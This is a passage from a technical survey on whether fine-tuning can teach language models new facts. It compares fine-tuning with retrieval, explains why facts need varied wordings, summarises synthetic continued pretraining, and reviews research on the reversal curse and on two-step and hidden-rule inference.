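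Comparing fine-tuning with RAG is useful for a developer who needs correct answers. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning adds facts, because a fine-tuned model can score worse than RAG and still have learned something. Testing that requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning or, better, with one that has learned the test format but not the facts. A good RAG score also doesn't show that the model knows a fact, because the supplied text can contain the answer. In the terms used for the Pellworth fact, a model that reads "Hanna Dressel" in its prompt has neither fitted nor recalled her name.

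However, the model may be able to do more with the fact while it is in the prompt. *The Future of Facts* summarises earlier work in which models generalised much better from text in the prompt than from fine-tuning when a question reversed a fact or combined facts in a syllogism.

### Using both

Developers can also fine-tune a model and give it retrieved passages. Ovadia and colleagues found that this combination did worse than RAG alone, so continued pretraining had apparently made their models worse at using the passages.

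Soudani and colleagues report that adding SFT to RAG helped models with up to 3 billion parameters and harmed larger ones. The benefit to smaller models is well supported, with improvements in 20 of 21 comparisons. The evidence of harm to larger models is weaker. Accuracy fell in 10 of 15 comparisons and rose in five, but only five of the falls were statistically significant, compared with four of the gains. Two of the significant gains were for Zephyr, which had written the training questions and may have benefited from training on its own style.

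Model size is probably not the main factor, because Kujanpää and colleagues saw the opposite pattern. Their training data may have been better, but they used ordinary retrieval. SFT lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average RAG score from 86.8% to 83.1% and slightly raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score, from 90.1% to 90.8%. Prompt distillation raised both models' averages.

How the weights are updated can matter far more. In Soudani and colleagues' PopQA tests, StableLM2 answered slightly more questions without passages after full fine-tuning (25.7%) than after LoRA (21.8%). But full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's ability to read answers from the prompt. With the right passage supplied, the fully fine-tuned version scored only 32.5%, compared with 82.1% for the LoRA version and 76.1% for the original.

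*DKL* (2026) proposes a way to limit such damage when developers use continued pretraining. They train the original pretrained model on the documents, then merge the changed weights into the version that already follows instructions, so they don't need to repeat the instruction tuning.

More recent training on large synthetic datasets seems to combine well with retrieval. Han and colleagues' trained models did better with RAG than the original models did in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on synthetic text improved a strong RAG system, and that the trained model came close to that system even without retrieval.

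### When retrieval fails

A RAG system's answers can only be as good as its search results. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model "will faithfully quote the wrong passage", according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). A reader may then find the answer more convincing because it comes with a source.

Soudani and colleagues measured how often real retrievers made this mistake. Even DPR, an embedding-based retriever that was among the best they tried, ranked the right page first for only 59.4% of PopQA questions. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 81.3% with perfect retrieval to 61.5% with DPR's top passage, which was still nearly twice its accuracy after SFT. Supplying three passages raised accuracy to 66.7%, and supplying five raised it to 67.9%. For most of the models they tried, the fourth and fifth passages made little or no difference, perhaps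 because they were mostly irrelevant.

Retrieval worked better for obscure subjects than for well-known ones, probably because fewer other pages mention the obscure ones. This makes RAG especially useful for the facts a model is least likely to know from pretraining.

RAG works less well when documents resemble one another. Many of the Reddit posts in Kujanpää and colleagues' experiment asked for similar advice, and their RAG system often mixed them up. One remedy is to include irrelevant documents in the prompts during SFT, so that the model learns to ignore them. This raised Llama 3's accuracy with RAG on the Reddit questions from 78.6% to 82.4%, but made the model worse at answering without retrieved documents.

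Knowledge in the weights can sometimes make up for a failed search. With DPR's top passage, SFT raised StableLM2's accuracy on PopQA from 55.7% to 61.4%. It also raised Mistral's from 60.1% to 61.2%, although it had lowered Mistral's score when retrieval was perfect. On the other two datasets, SFT made Mistral less accurate with either retriever, so the facts it had learned did not reliably make up for its reduced ability to use the retrieved text.

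## Why does a fact have to be repeated in many wordings?

The training runs that came closest to RAG gave the model each fact many times, in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show in *Physics of Language Models* why one wording may not be enough. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and pretrained small models from scratch on short biographies about them. They then ran SFT on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half. The tested facts therefore came from the biographies, and SFT only had to teach the models to answer questions about them.

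In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The model learned to complete these biographies almost perfectly, and full fine-tuning taught it nearly all the answers about half of the people. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model, with about 6,800 parameters for each person, also failed to answer questions about the other half after seeing every biography 1,350 times.

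Accuracy rose sharply when Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person several different biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Questions about the other half answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

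Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording, so the phrase "many wordings" is slightly misleading. A single shuffled biography did not help, because the training data still contained only one sentence order for each person.

### What the model attaches the fact to

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state, and applied it at six points in the biography, each just before one of the six facts. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word directly before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model evidently couldn't identify the employer from the person's name without the birth date, university and other details that came before the employer.

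The pretraining loss doesn't penalize a model for tying a fact to one particular wording. Suppose the only text about the Pellworth Observatory reads: "The Pellworth Observatory opened in 1911 on Carrow Hill. Its founder was Hanna Dressel." After enough repetitions, the model can predict "Hanna" from "Carrow Hill. Its founder was" with a loss close to zero, while ignoring the observatory's name. But the question "Who founded the Pellworth Observatory?" doesn't contain those words, so the model no longer has the clues it relied on.

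If other texts mention the founder before the hill, or leave out the hill, the observatory's name becomes the only clue that always works. The same thing seems to have happened when each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies. The classifier could then predict the employer almost perfectly before the model had read any of the six facts. In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only the person's name. The more accurately a classifier could predict the facts from the resulting internal state, the more questions the model answered after SFT.

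Another version of the biographies supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the degree subject, and the employer before the place of work. The model predicted the second fact in a pair much better when given the first. It had learned to predict the birth city partly from the birth date, although the two were unrelated.

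SFT on question-and-answer pairs gives the model fewer chances to make this mistake, because a short question contains little besides the name and what is being asked. This may be part of why Zhao and colleagues taught facts more successfully with pairs than with articles. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments is consistent with this explanation. They mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for SFT. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It first learned the answers from the questions, and only later learned to connect them with the biographies.

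If the model sees only one question about the observatory, it may link "Hanna Dressel" to the exact wording of that question rather than to the observatory.

A fact may not need several wordings of its own if the model has learned similar facts in several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the pretraining data, each with five varied biographies, and ran SFT only on questions about the added people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that a model that had learned other capitals in five formats could recall new fictional ones in a format it had not seen them in.

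A large pretrained model often fails to store a new fact properly from a single document, even though it has read many varied texts about famous people and places. Those texts may help only if they resemble the new document. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the 100,000 newcomers with general English text, the model still couldn't answer questions about the original people.

### Room for the facts in a small adapter

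Facts might also be hard to teach because the weights have too little space for them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. A birth city chosen at random from 200 takes log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits, and all the independent details about one person take 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people, then calculated from each model's loss how many bits it had learned.

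The best models held about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, and no model held more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

Rewording a fact takes up hardly any of a model's storage capacity. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored slightly less than models trained on varied ones, and Allen-Zhu and Li think the former wasted capacity on memorising sentence structures. When Llama 2 rewrote each biography 40 times, storing the facts didn't require a model 40 times as large. Yet models that had seen only the fixed biographies could answer almost no questions about the people in them, so a model can store many facts that it cannot recall.

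These rates give a rough idea of what a LoRA adapter (the set of small matrices that LoRA trains) could hold. Suppose that a model has 32 layers, and that a developer applies LoRA with a rank of 8 to two matrices in each layer, both 4,096 by 4,096. Each matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers, so the adapter has

$$P = 32 \times 2 \times 65{,}536 \approx 4.2 \text{ million}$$

parameters, less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model. At *r* bits per parameter and *b* bits per fact, it can hold *rP*/*b* facts. The founder of an invented observatory, picked from a million names, takes about 20 bits. The last column of the table assumes that a question-and-answer pair is 20 tokens long.

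| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter | Founders the adapter could hold | People it could hold, at 47.6 bits each | Training tokens needed to fill it with founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 210,000 | 88,000 | 420 million |
| 1,000 | 2 | 420,000 | 176,000 | 8.4 billion |

A developer who wants to teach a model 1,000 founders needs 20,000 bits of space, or about 0.5% of the smaller capacity. But training on one pair per founder for three epochs would give each fact only three exposures, which is far too few.

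The calculation may overestimate how much the adapter can hold, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained all the weights of their models from scratch, and an adapter attached to fixed weights may hold less per parameter. But even at a tenth of a bit per parameter, this adapter could hold about 21,000 founders. The exposure counts are also uncertain, because they come from models that were nearly full, and a pretrained model with spare capacity may need fewer exposures. Gekhman and colleagues' model fitted all its unknown facts within 50 epochs, although each type of question had only one wording.

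Storage capacity could become a problem if the facts make up a small part of the training data. When seven-eighths of the tokens were useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as models trained without those tokens. After 1,000 exposures, the loss was only about a quarter. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text also reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which texts contained useful knowledge. This could matter to a developer who mixes a few new facts into a large set of ordinary conversations, although Allen-Zhu and Li tested pretraining, not SFT.

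### Counting questions by length or by fact

Mecklenburg and colleagues directly tested how extra question-and-answer pairs affect SFT. They taught GPT-4 about the five sports events of 2023 using two kinds of training set, and trained on each set for three epochs. For the first kind, GPT-4 wrote questions about each section of a Wikipedia article until their total length was one, five or ten times that of the section. For the second, GPT-4 broke each article into simple statements, such as that Jon Rahm won the Masters, and wrote one, five or ten questions about each statement.

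Expanding the length-based training sets from one to five times the length of the article improved accuracy on every event, by as much as 78.6% in relative terms for the golf tournament. Expanding them from five to ten times added 26.8% for the Cricket World Cup but only 1% for the college basketball tournament. For a sixth event, the 2018 football World Cup, the longest set made the model worse. GPT-4 already answered 71.2% of the questions about that tournament correctly before SFT, and Mecklenburg and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of similar questions made its knowledge less flexible.

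Sets based on facts gave steadier gains, and accuracy never fell as they grew. They also led to a fairer test, because its questions covered every statement. The models trained on the length-based sets did worse on this test than on their own. When those sets were five times as long as the articles, the models' accuracy was 12.8% to 37.3% lower in relative terms, depending on the event. Their training had left out some facts, and writing more questions about the others didn't help.

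The two kinds of set differ in size as well as coverage. A set with ten questions per fact was 20 to 29 times as long as the article, so part of its advantage may come from more training. To separate variety from repetition, Mecklenburg and colleagues compared ten questions per fact for three epochs with five questions per fact for six epochs, which gave each fact 30 exposures in both cases. Ten questions worked better for all six events, though sometimes by only 3% to 5%, and one of the five-question models had overfitted badly.

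This advantage is small compared with the jump from one biography to five in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. The first few wordings may provide most of the benefit, since they are enough to rule out the most misleading clues. A short question also contains fewer such clues than a biography. For GPT-4, the number of exposures seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of wordings. Doubling the epochs raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points with one question per fact and 10 points with ten, so even 30 exposures had probably not been enough for the model to learn every event.

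Even so, after SFT on ten questions per fact, GPT-4 trailed RAG on the new events by about as much as the original GPT-4 trailed RAG on the 2018 World Cup. By this measure, a few epochs of SFT had taught the new events roughly as well as pretraining had taught an old one. GPT-4 generated both the training and test questions, and was instructed to produce some of the ten by paraphrasing. The test therefore measures recall under mild changes of wording, which is easier than answering whatever a user might ask.

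### Hundreds of synthetic tokens for each original one

Documents need far more rewording than this. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. Continued pretraining on the original texts made the model worse at answering questions about them. Possible reasons are that so much training on a narrow set of texts damaged its general command of English, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways.

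Paraphrasing had a limited effect. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the texts repeatedly with three different prompts, but stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the originals, because accuracy was rising too slowly. Ten paraphrases also gave only a modest gain in the comparison of continued pretraining with RAG. A paraphrase changes a document's wording but tends to keep the same facts next to each other.

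Their own method, EntiGraph, changes which facts appear together:

1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists its important people, places, concepts and other entities.
2. For each pair of entities, and each group of three, GPT-4 writes a new text about how they are related in the document.

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it could produce 1,330 texts. EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original token. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 on these tokens for two epochs, along with some general pretraining text. Without access to the documents, the model's accuracy on four-option questions about them rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% with RAG, so the training achieved about 80% of RAG's gain. *Continually self-improving AI* reports the same experiment, so its result isn't independent support.

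GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Llama 3 and may have added its own knowledge to the texts. But this can hardly explain the whole improvement, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the questions without seeing the documents, less than the trained Llama 3.

After further instruction tuning, the EntiGraph model could also summarise an article when given only its title and author. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries, it included more of the important points with only slightly more false claims, whereas a model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims. The summaries are evidence that the EntiGraph model could recall the articles' contents as well as recognise them.

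### Where the gains level off

Each doubling of the amount of EntiGraph text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, but Yang and colleagues expect it to level off eventually and use a simplified model of learning to explain why.

In this simplified model, a language model trained on a document learns the relations between entities that the document states, but not those that follow from them. Suppose one chapter says that Hanna Dressel founded the Pellworth Observatory and another says that the observatory is in Carrow. Training on the chapters teaches both relations, but not the relation between Dressel and Carrow. Training on a synthetic text that states this third relation directly teaches it too, even though the text contains only what a reader could have worked out from the chapters.

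After *t* synthetic texts, the expected share of relations that the model knows is approximately

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k} \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of relations that the document states, and *C* is the further share that follows from those. Some relations are slower to appear than others, so the sum is taken over groups of missing relations. Group *k* makes up a share μ(*k*) of the missing relations, and each relation in it has a chance *a<sub>k</sub>* of appearing in each new text.

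Suppose half of the missing relations have a 1% chance of appearing in each new text and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 100 texts, the model has learned about 36% of them. After 1,000, it has learned 82%, including nearly all of those with a 1% chance, and most further texts repeat relations it has already learned. Accuracy approaches *p* + *C* as *t* grows but cannot exceed it, because rewriting the document can't add facts that the document doesn't imply.

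The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. However, a flexible formula can fit a smooth curve without describing its cause, and the plateau it predicts lies beyond the data. The assumption that the model remembers only what it has read is also too strict, because the pretrained model can draw some conclusions by itself.

The method used to generate text may matter less than the amount and variety of the text. *SPA* uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for outputs such as a list of key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers or an explanation in the style of a teacher. It runs these prompts up to 3,200 times for each of 200 Wikipedia passages, producing about 120 million tokens, or 4,000 for each original token. *SPA* reports that continued pretraining on this text matches or beats more complex methods, including EntiGraph, when every method generates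 the same large amount of text.

The early gains may need only a small share of the generated text. An existing method gained more than 12 points by going from 5 to 27 samples per passage. If those samples were about as long as the ones in *SPA*, this was an increase from about 6 to 34 generated tokens per original token, less than a hundredth of the full 4,000. Some methods train the text generator by reinforcement learning, with the trained model's test scores as the reward. *SPA* warns that these methods can do well with little text but gain less and less from more, because their generators start to produce similar texts and the extra exposures add little variety.

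In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a model chooses ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it, linking it to other knowledge or drawing analogies. A model then uses these strategies to write new training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text correctly answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. This was 313% better than ordinary fine-tuning, which implies a baseline of about 16%. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, the model scored only 26%, though this was still well above the implied 10% for ordinary fine-tuning.

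### New facts for a model from 1930

In all these studies, some of the facts could already have been in the model's pretraining data. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. It tests Talkie on 1,000 facts about later people and events, with 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. The pretraining data can't describe a war or an election that happened decades later, though it may mention someone who became famous in the 1930s.

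The training closely resembles prompt distillation, with a frozen copy of Talkie as the teacher and another copy as the student. Yuan and colleagues use other language models to turn Wikipedia summaries into passages, questions and answers, and to improve these examples over up to 20 rounds of training and testing. A hidden test checks whether Talkie keeps its knowledge of the world before 1931.

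The loss and all the training settings stay the same, so differences in Talkie's scores come from the examples, apart from random variation. Yuan and colleagues report that Kimi-3 had the best overall score of the seven models they compared, mainly because it did well on this task. This agrees with the other evidence that how training data presents a fact affects whether a model learns it. But the test is multiple choice, and Talkie's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so the test measures recognition rather than recall.

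### Pretraining resumed

It is debatable whether training on hundreds of synthetic tokens per original token still counts as fine-tuning. EntiGraph and *SPA* use the pretraining loss on plain documents and describe their training as continued pretraining. They also imitate how pretraining teaches well-known facts. A model learns who wrote *Hamlet* from a huge number of texts that mention Shakespeare and the play in different contexts, and EntiGraph produces similar variety for a fact that only one article mentions.

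EntiGraph's training resembles pretraining in how often and in how many wordings each fact appears, but it is far smaller. Two epochs on 455 million tokens come to 910 million tokens, about 0.006% of the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues give for leading open models. Other projects that use continued pretraining to adapt a model to medicine, law or programming train on between 15 billion and several hundred billion tokens.

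The same is true of synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many machine-generated documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true. Although SDF is called fine-tuning, its successes are evidence about training on varied documents, not on question-and-answer pairs.

Such results show that a model can still store new facts in its weights after its original pretraining, and recall them, if the new data has enough of the variety that pretraining data has. The results don't show that a typical SFT dataset has this variety. If a dataset includes each new fact in a single answer, the model sees only one wording of that fact, perhaps three times.

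An SFT dataset of ordinary size can include ten questions about each of 1,000 facts, which makes 10,000 question-answer pairs, or about 200,000 tokens. Mecklenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn many of the facts from this, and more epochs would probably teach it more of them. But a developer who chooses examples for their style has no reason to write ten questions about the same fact, so most SFT datasets are poorly suited to adding knowledge.

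## Can the model draw inferences from a fact it was fine-tuned on?

A model fine-tuned on ten questions about the same fact may learn to recall it in new wordings. But people often need a conclusion that follows from a fact, and no training set can include every conclusion. Researchers have tested four main kinds of inference, shown here with invented examples.

| Inference | What the training data states | What the test asks |
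|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The founder of the Pellworth Observatory is Hanna Dressel | Which observatory did Hanna Dressel found? |
| Two-step chain | The same fact, and that Dressel comes from Trieste | Which city does the founder of the Pellworth Observatory come from? |
| Syllogism | All Pellworth telescopes are Dressel refractors, and all Dressel refractors have brass tubes | Do all Pellworth telescopes have brass tubes? |
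| Hidden rule | The distances from an unnamed city to many known cities | Which city is it? |

### Reversing a fact

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence documents about invented celebrities. Some documents put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. They then tested the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on wordings that were not in the fine-tuning data.

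| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When given a description, the model not only scored near zero but also assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random celebrity's name. Berglund and colleagues also tried adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, but neither helped.

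Another experiment trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. When the instruction gave the question before the answer, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. When it gave the answer first, they answered correctly less than 7% of the time, probably by chance.

SFT on question-and-answer pairs should have the same weakness. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model can reverse a fact only if it is explicitly trained to predict the entity the fact starts from. For the question "Who founded the Pellworth Observatory?", that entity is the observatory. The SFT loss covers only the answer, so the model isn't trained to predict the observatory's name.

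Facts from pretraining show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap, because the second test included only pairs GPT-4 had got right in the first. This evidence is less direct than the fine-tuning results, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4 saw each fact in each order. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

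One objection to the slogan that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" is that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inference (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Even if Hanna Dressel is an astronomer, she isn't necessarily the answer to a question about an unnamed astronomer. Berglund and colleagues meant each description to fit only one person, so the objection applies to the slogan more than to their experiment.

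Most remedies change what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. A model would also see "The founder of the Pellworth Observatory is Hanna Dressel" as "Hanna Dressel is Pellworth Observatory the of founder The". With the same amount of computation, this did far better on reversal tasks than standard training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that adding a form of regularisation to the training data is enough to overcome the reversal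 curse in ordinary models.

A model may pass a reversal test without having learned to infer one direction from the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that passed such tests after training with some words hidden, and found little sign of a single representation of each fact. The models seemed to store the two directions separately.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used the same invented celebrities and found the reversal curse in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer model than GPT-3. However, published fine-tuning tests mostly use models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how strongly the curse affects 2026 frontier models. More pretraining data may hide the curse for famous facts, which appear in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues expect it to persist for other facts, even in models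 trained on the whole internet, because most facts appear there only rarely.

### Chaining two facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used SFT on question-and-answer pairs to teach four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about invented couples. One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each question and its answer appeared in 30 wordings.

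There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, training also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), once with a direct answer and once with the steps written out, so the models could learn to chain facts. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the single facts and then tested on the two-step questions.

The models learned the single facts perfectly. They answered most of the new two-step questions correctly when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, it was about the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so there was no sign of partial success, as with reversal.

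These results help explain the low scores on chained questions in Dai and colleagues' experiment, which could have come from a failure to recall the individual facts. When given a two-step question, Balesni and colleagues' models could recall both facts and write them down, but they couldn't combine the facts without writing them out.

One possible reason is that a model processes each token through its layers in a fixed order. If the layers that store Hay's birthplace come before those that store Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up where she was born. But if this were the only obstacle, about half of the chains should work by luck. Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training the early layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, but accuracy without written steps still didn't rise above chance. An extra loss that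 rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name internally didn't help either.

The models did better under two other conditions. In one, both facts appeared in the same training document, which raised accuracy on direct answers above chance. The models may not have chained the facts in this case, because a document that mentions Russ and then the city of Showing trains a model to predict the city directly from Russ's name.

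The other was to make only one of the facts new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-step questions that combined these with facts the model could know from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 datasets, the model correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the new facts alone, about 65% of those about the old facts alone, and about 20% of the two-step questions when it answered without writing anything first. It presumably needed to know both facts to answer a two-step question, so its score was nearly a third of the maximum of about 65%.

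Nobody has a good explanation for why one old fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer but leaves the name in a form that the model can't use to look up the next fact. But this doesn't explain their result, because the model also learned "Scala" as an answer. Perhaps pretraining has linked Scala to so many other facts that the model can find them from any internal trace of the name.

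The higher scores that Raghavendra and colleagues reported on two-step questions about recent news fit these findings, because only one of the facts had to be new and the models had learned to write down the first step.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts and, separately, placed the same texts in its prompt. Most of the texts were single statements or short articles, so the fine-tuning was mainly training on documents. They scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers.

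The model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly when the documents about invented celebrities were in its prompt. When it was fine-tuned on the documents instead, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description said, so the score partly measures a tendency to give familiar answers. Berglund and colleagues' comparison of probabilities is better evidence that the model hadn't learned the reversed fact at all.

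Fine-tuning did better on syllogisms made of nonsense words. For example, after training on "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model has to infer that all troff are yomp. Its accuracy was above chance, but much lower than when the statements were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on association, since it had seen "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp". Association gives the right answer here but fails if the statements begin with "some", because two such statements usually imply nothing about how the other two words are related. Both statements also appeared in the same training example, which made the task easier, as it did for the invented couples.

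A larger test used 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations between the categories came from the real world, but the categories had nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone allowed the model to reverse some of these relations. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might also have learned that eagles have wings, and could use that to infer that eagles are birds. Connected facts may therefore be easier to reverse than the unrelated facts in a typical experiment. But when the training texts stated only which larger group a category belonged to, the model did badly at inferring the category's other properties, even with the texts in the prompt.

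A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, including on syllogisms. The advantage of putting the texts in the prompt therefore depends on how well a model can reason about a long text.

Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training texts in its prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset was nearly as accurate as putting the training texts in the prompt for the celebrities, and often more accurate for the made-up categories. Splitting the documents into single sentences made the added text more useful, probably because a model learns less from a sentence when the preceding text already reveals the answer.

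This is a practical remedy, but it moves the inference from the fine-tuned model to whichever model writes the training data. The fine-tuned model may only need to recall a conclusion stated in the new data. The amount of data can also grow quickly. For 1,000 observatories, a developer needs 1,000 reversed facts. If the model can also recall ten facts about each founder, there are 10,000 two-step questions about founders alone.

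### Inferring what no example states

The strongest evidence that fine-tuned models can make inferences comes from a different kind of task. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train GPT-3.5 on questions about the distances between known cities and hidden cities with labels such as "City 50337". None of the training answers named the hidden city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples.

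The models gave the right name for City 50337 (Paris, for instance) 56% of the time on average when asked afterwards what it was. They also assigned a probability of 57% to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although no training example mentioned food. They answered these questions without written reasoning.

The same method worked, with varying success, on other hidden information:

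- **Coins.** After training on individual coin flips, the models had to judge whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but comparing the probabilities they gave to "0.8" identified the right coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5.
- **Boolean variables.** The training examples gave only whether sums of several hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. The models gave the right value of each variable a probability of 80% on average.
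- **Functions.** From pairs of inputs and outputs, models learned to write definitions of simple functions such as *x* + 14. They could also work backwards from an output to an input.
- **Combined functions.** When a question required applying one learned function to the result of another, the models beat the baseline by only 6%. For adding or subtracting functions, they beat it by 20%, even though training had included examples of both tasks with other functions.

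Working backwards from a function's output looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues think the curse doesn't apply here because the model can identify a simple function and use what it learned in pretraining about inverting it. No such rule would let the model work out an invented founder's name. Naming the local food of City 50337 resembles the successful two-step questions in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, since only the city's identity is new.

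The results probably also differ because of what lowers the training loss in each case. A model that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict the city's distance from thousands of places, so finding the hidden fact lowers the loss. Reversing the Pellworth fact doesn't help a model predict any training answer. Chaining did help to predict some answers about the invented couples, but with only 450 examples in many wordings, the models could memorise those answers instead.

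In Treutlein and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 did worse with training examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. However, they put at most 200 examples in the prompt, used thousands for fine-tuning, and didn't allow written reasoning. Together with Lampinen and colleagues' results, this suggests that a prompt works well when it states the premises plainly, but fine-tuning can work better when the model has to combine many weak clues.

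*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats both the hidden-city result and the evidence that models can describe the behaviour they are learning in fine-tuning as cases of inferring a general pattern from many observations. Neither shows that a model can draw conclusions from a single stated fact, which is what most developers want when they add knowledge.

### Memorising first

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can use facts it first learned as meaningless associations. The model first learned by next-word prediction to complete strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was an arbitrary symbol. It then underwent SFT on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", to give the symbol a meaning.

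After memorising 100 facts for each of five relations, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. One epoch of SFT on half of the facts, using one wording per relation, raised this to 76%. In a test on authors, training on a question about one memorised fact brought accuracy on new wordings to about 75%. Later training can therefore turn an isolated mapping into a fact the model can recall, even without repeating that fact.

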